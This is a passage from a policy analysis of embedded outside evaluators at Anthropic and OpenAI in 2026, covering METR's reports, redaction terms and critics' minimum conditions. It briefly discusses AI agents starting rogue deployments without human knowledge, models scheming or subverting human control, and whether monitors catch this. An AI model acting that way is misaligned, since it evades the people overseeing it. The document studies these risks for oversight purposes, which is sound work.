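Apollo Research plans to do this kind of work itself, so it has a stake in the argument. It is also "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it acknowledges that nobody has yet seen true schemers emerge outside experiments, which makes it hard to know what to test for. The argument about internal use is better supported, because the Hugging Face break-in and the incidents with Claude Mythos Preview both happened before a release. But earlier access alone would not have prevented them, because someone would also have had to be watching the right system at the right time.

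### Four companies in four weeks

METR tried a company-wide approach in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the assessment window as 16 February to 16 March. That is 21 weekdays for four companies, about as long as is appropriate for evaluating one model under the European code. The whole project took longer, since METR published the report in May.

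Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to find or shut down.

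In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR credits the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access for this conclusion, which puts a limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects needed. METR doesn't base this explanation on the number of days.

One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, with access to internal systems, to test how well the company monitored its AI agents. METR lists this as a separate exercise.

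The companies could remove non-public information about themselves from the Frontier Risk Report but had no right to approve the report as a whole. This put METR in a better position than it was in with GPT-5.6 Sol a month later. However, before approving the use of its information, any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, even if it did so because its results looked bad.

METR is unusually frank about the other compromises it made. It depends on good relations with the companies, which affected both the silent exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness is a reason to trust it more. But because of these compromises, readers can't infer much about a company from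 the absence of criticism.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR next studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. At eight hours a day, that is roughly 1,100 tester-hours over 57 weekdays.

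According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR examined performance data on released and unreleased models, figures for computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on tasks with clear answers 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

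After eleven weeks, METR still had no precise answer, and neither did Anthropic's own researchers, who had worked with the models for longer. METR writes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both sides with significant uncertainty.

The long stay changed what METR could say about Anthropic's own risk thresholds. METR had left such thresholds aside in its test of Claude Opus 5.5, which probably fell within the same eleven weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the longer project, does address them. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

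METR had read a private version of the Risk Report and much other internal data. Ten weeks of ordinary outside testing would probably not have supported the same judgement, so access to the data seems to have mattered at least as much as the time.

The public can check little of this because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

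### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes a wider arrangement that gives a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

METR's team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the main terms:

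- METR's staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.
- Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.
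- METR can describe the redactions publicly and give its opinion on whether they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident inspectors inside the largest banks. METR has similar daily access but not the same authority, because Anthropic invited it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its inspectors.

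Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions instead. This solution is reasonable only if they can show enough of their evidence for others to judge those conclusions.

The announcement came two weeks before METR's eleven-week study ended, and Anthropic could still redact any non-public information for that study. METR's November findings are therefore a poor guide to how the narrower redaction rules will work.

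### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four outside groups. Apollo Research and METR were already partners. Goodfire is a company that studies how AI models work internally, and Transluce is a nonprofit research lab. A dash in the table marks a figure missing from the accounts discussed here.

| Evaluator | Length | People | What it will examine | What it will publish |
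|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 4 months | 6 | Whether models try to subvert human control | Two reports |
| METR | – | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – |
| Goodfire | – | – | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work progresses |
| Transluce | 6 weeks | – | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, on released models only |

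Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) asks whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke them into it, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind it. Only the question about tests resembles an ordinary evaluation before release, and answering the other three requires OpenAI's records.

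*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo Research selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. This covers parts of all three kinds of access that Apollo Research asked for in July. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines and sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

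OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish claims based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so.

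Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account of any of the agreements. The six-week pilot starts in early December, so it includes Christmas and New Year. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Those staff will see a handful of models with their raw reasoning, some of OpenAI's internal tests, and a large number of transcripts. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI refuses.

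Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This restriction undercuts one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators, which is to learn about a model's risks before it is released, or even if it never is. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but not to the public.

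The agreements may also change how much time OpenAI has to react. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the assessors publish. OpenAI then has until publication, rather than release, to react, and publication may come weeks after its staff have started using the model. The delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it also means the public learns later about risks that already exist.

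### What critics wanted instead

On 12 September, before OpenAI made these agreements, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic had already made a similar commitment. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let credible partners do valuable work, but he argued that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. He thought they might well satisfy the White House Accord, which OpenAI cited instead, and he feared that the company was retreating from the stronger commitment.

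Mowshowitz is right about the pledge. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee, even though it had good reason to present its own project favorably.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the practical differences. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots".

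These limits matter most for problems that nobody has thought of yet. An evaluator who knows what to look for can request the relevant records, but no list of approved documents would lead them to something an employee might mention over lunch, such as a monitor that had been failing for a month. Anthropic's published terms are better on this point because they encourage open conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo Research's July essay suggests a reason for caution about conversations. A developer can stop people from copying huge amounts of training data, but someone can reveal an important detail of a training method to an outsider in a sentence or two, and no technical control can undo the disclosure. Confidentiality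 agreements are the usual remedy, and auditors and security firms already work under them.

There was in fact a set of proposed conditions before OpenAI signed anything. More than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September. They asked for the following:

1. Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings.
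2. Companies should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them disclose disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to time-limited redactions for a few critical interests, and to speak freely to the company's board.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

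OpenAI's programme does well on the request for several evaluators, and Transluce can take concerns directly to the board's committee. It falls short on access. OpenAI can also redact "other non-public information" from Transluce's report, a much broader right than the signatories wanted. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, was one of the signatories, which suggests that Transluce accepted weaker terms to get started.

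Goodfire's independence is also less clear. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work, and Mowshowitz thought the project looked like contract work for OpenAI. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The project may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it seems more like technical help than outside scrutiny.

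None of the five conditions sets a minimum length of stay, though the same forum's AEF-1 standard suggests 20 business days for an evaluation. An evaluator with a senior employee's access for one week would meet all five conditions but would spend much of that week learning how the company's systems work.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results of this access useful. The rule on employee conversations illustrates the problem. If an engineer tells Apollo Research that a test was faulty, Apollo Research has learned an important fact, but readers get evidence only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo Research can prove it another way. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in comments that EconoTimes took from TechCrunch that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Outsiders can't easily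 repeat a test that uses an internal model and confidential data.

### How far the stays narrow the gap

If all six members of Apollo Research's team work full time for four months, they will put in about 4,000 hours. The simple search formula used earlier gives them an 86% chance of finding a flaw that takes an average of 2,000 hours to find, compared with 27% for four testers who have 20 days. But the team has four questions to answer. If it splits its time evenly among them and the flaw is relevant to only one, the chance falls to about 39%.

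Embedded evaluators can also study earlier checkpoints and internal use, which no testing period before release could cover. But they may get less time with the final version. An evaluator could spend four months inside a company and still not test the version that is released, if the developer finishes it after the evaluator leaves. Short tests before release are therefore still needed, and METR carried out both a short test and an embedded stay at Anthropic in the same autumn.

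Employees still have important advantages over visiting evaluators. Six visitors can follow only a small part of a frontier developer's work, and at OpenAI they follow the part both sides agreed on beforehand. Employees see problems in other projects as they happen, and they stay after the agreement ends. The company also decides whether to invite the evaluators back.

There may not be enough evaluators for many such stays. One organization, METR, is working inside Anthropic, has two assessments planned at OpenAI, and tentatively intends to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026.

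By early December, nearly all the published results came from METR, including the Frontier Risk Report, the study of research speed at Anthropic and the accompanying review of the company's Risk Report. Apollo Research's announcement was less than three weeks old, and Transluce had not yet begun. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.
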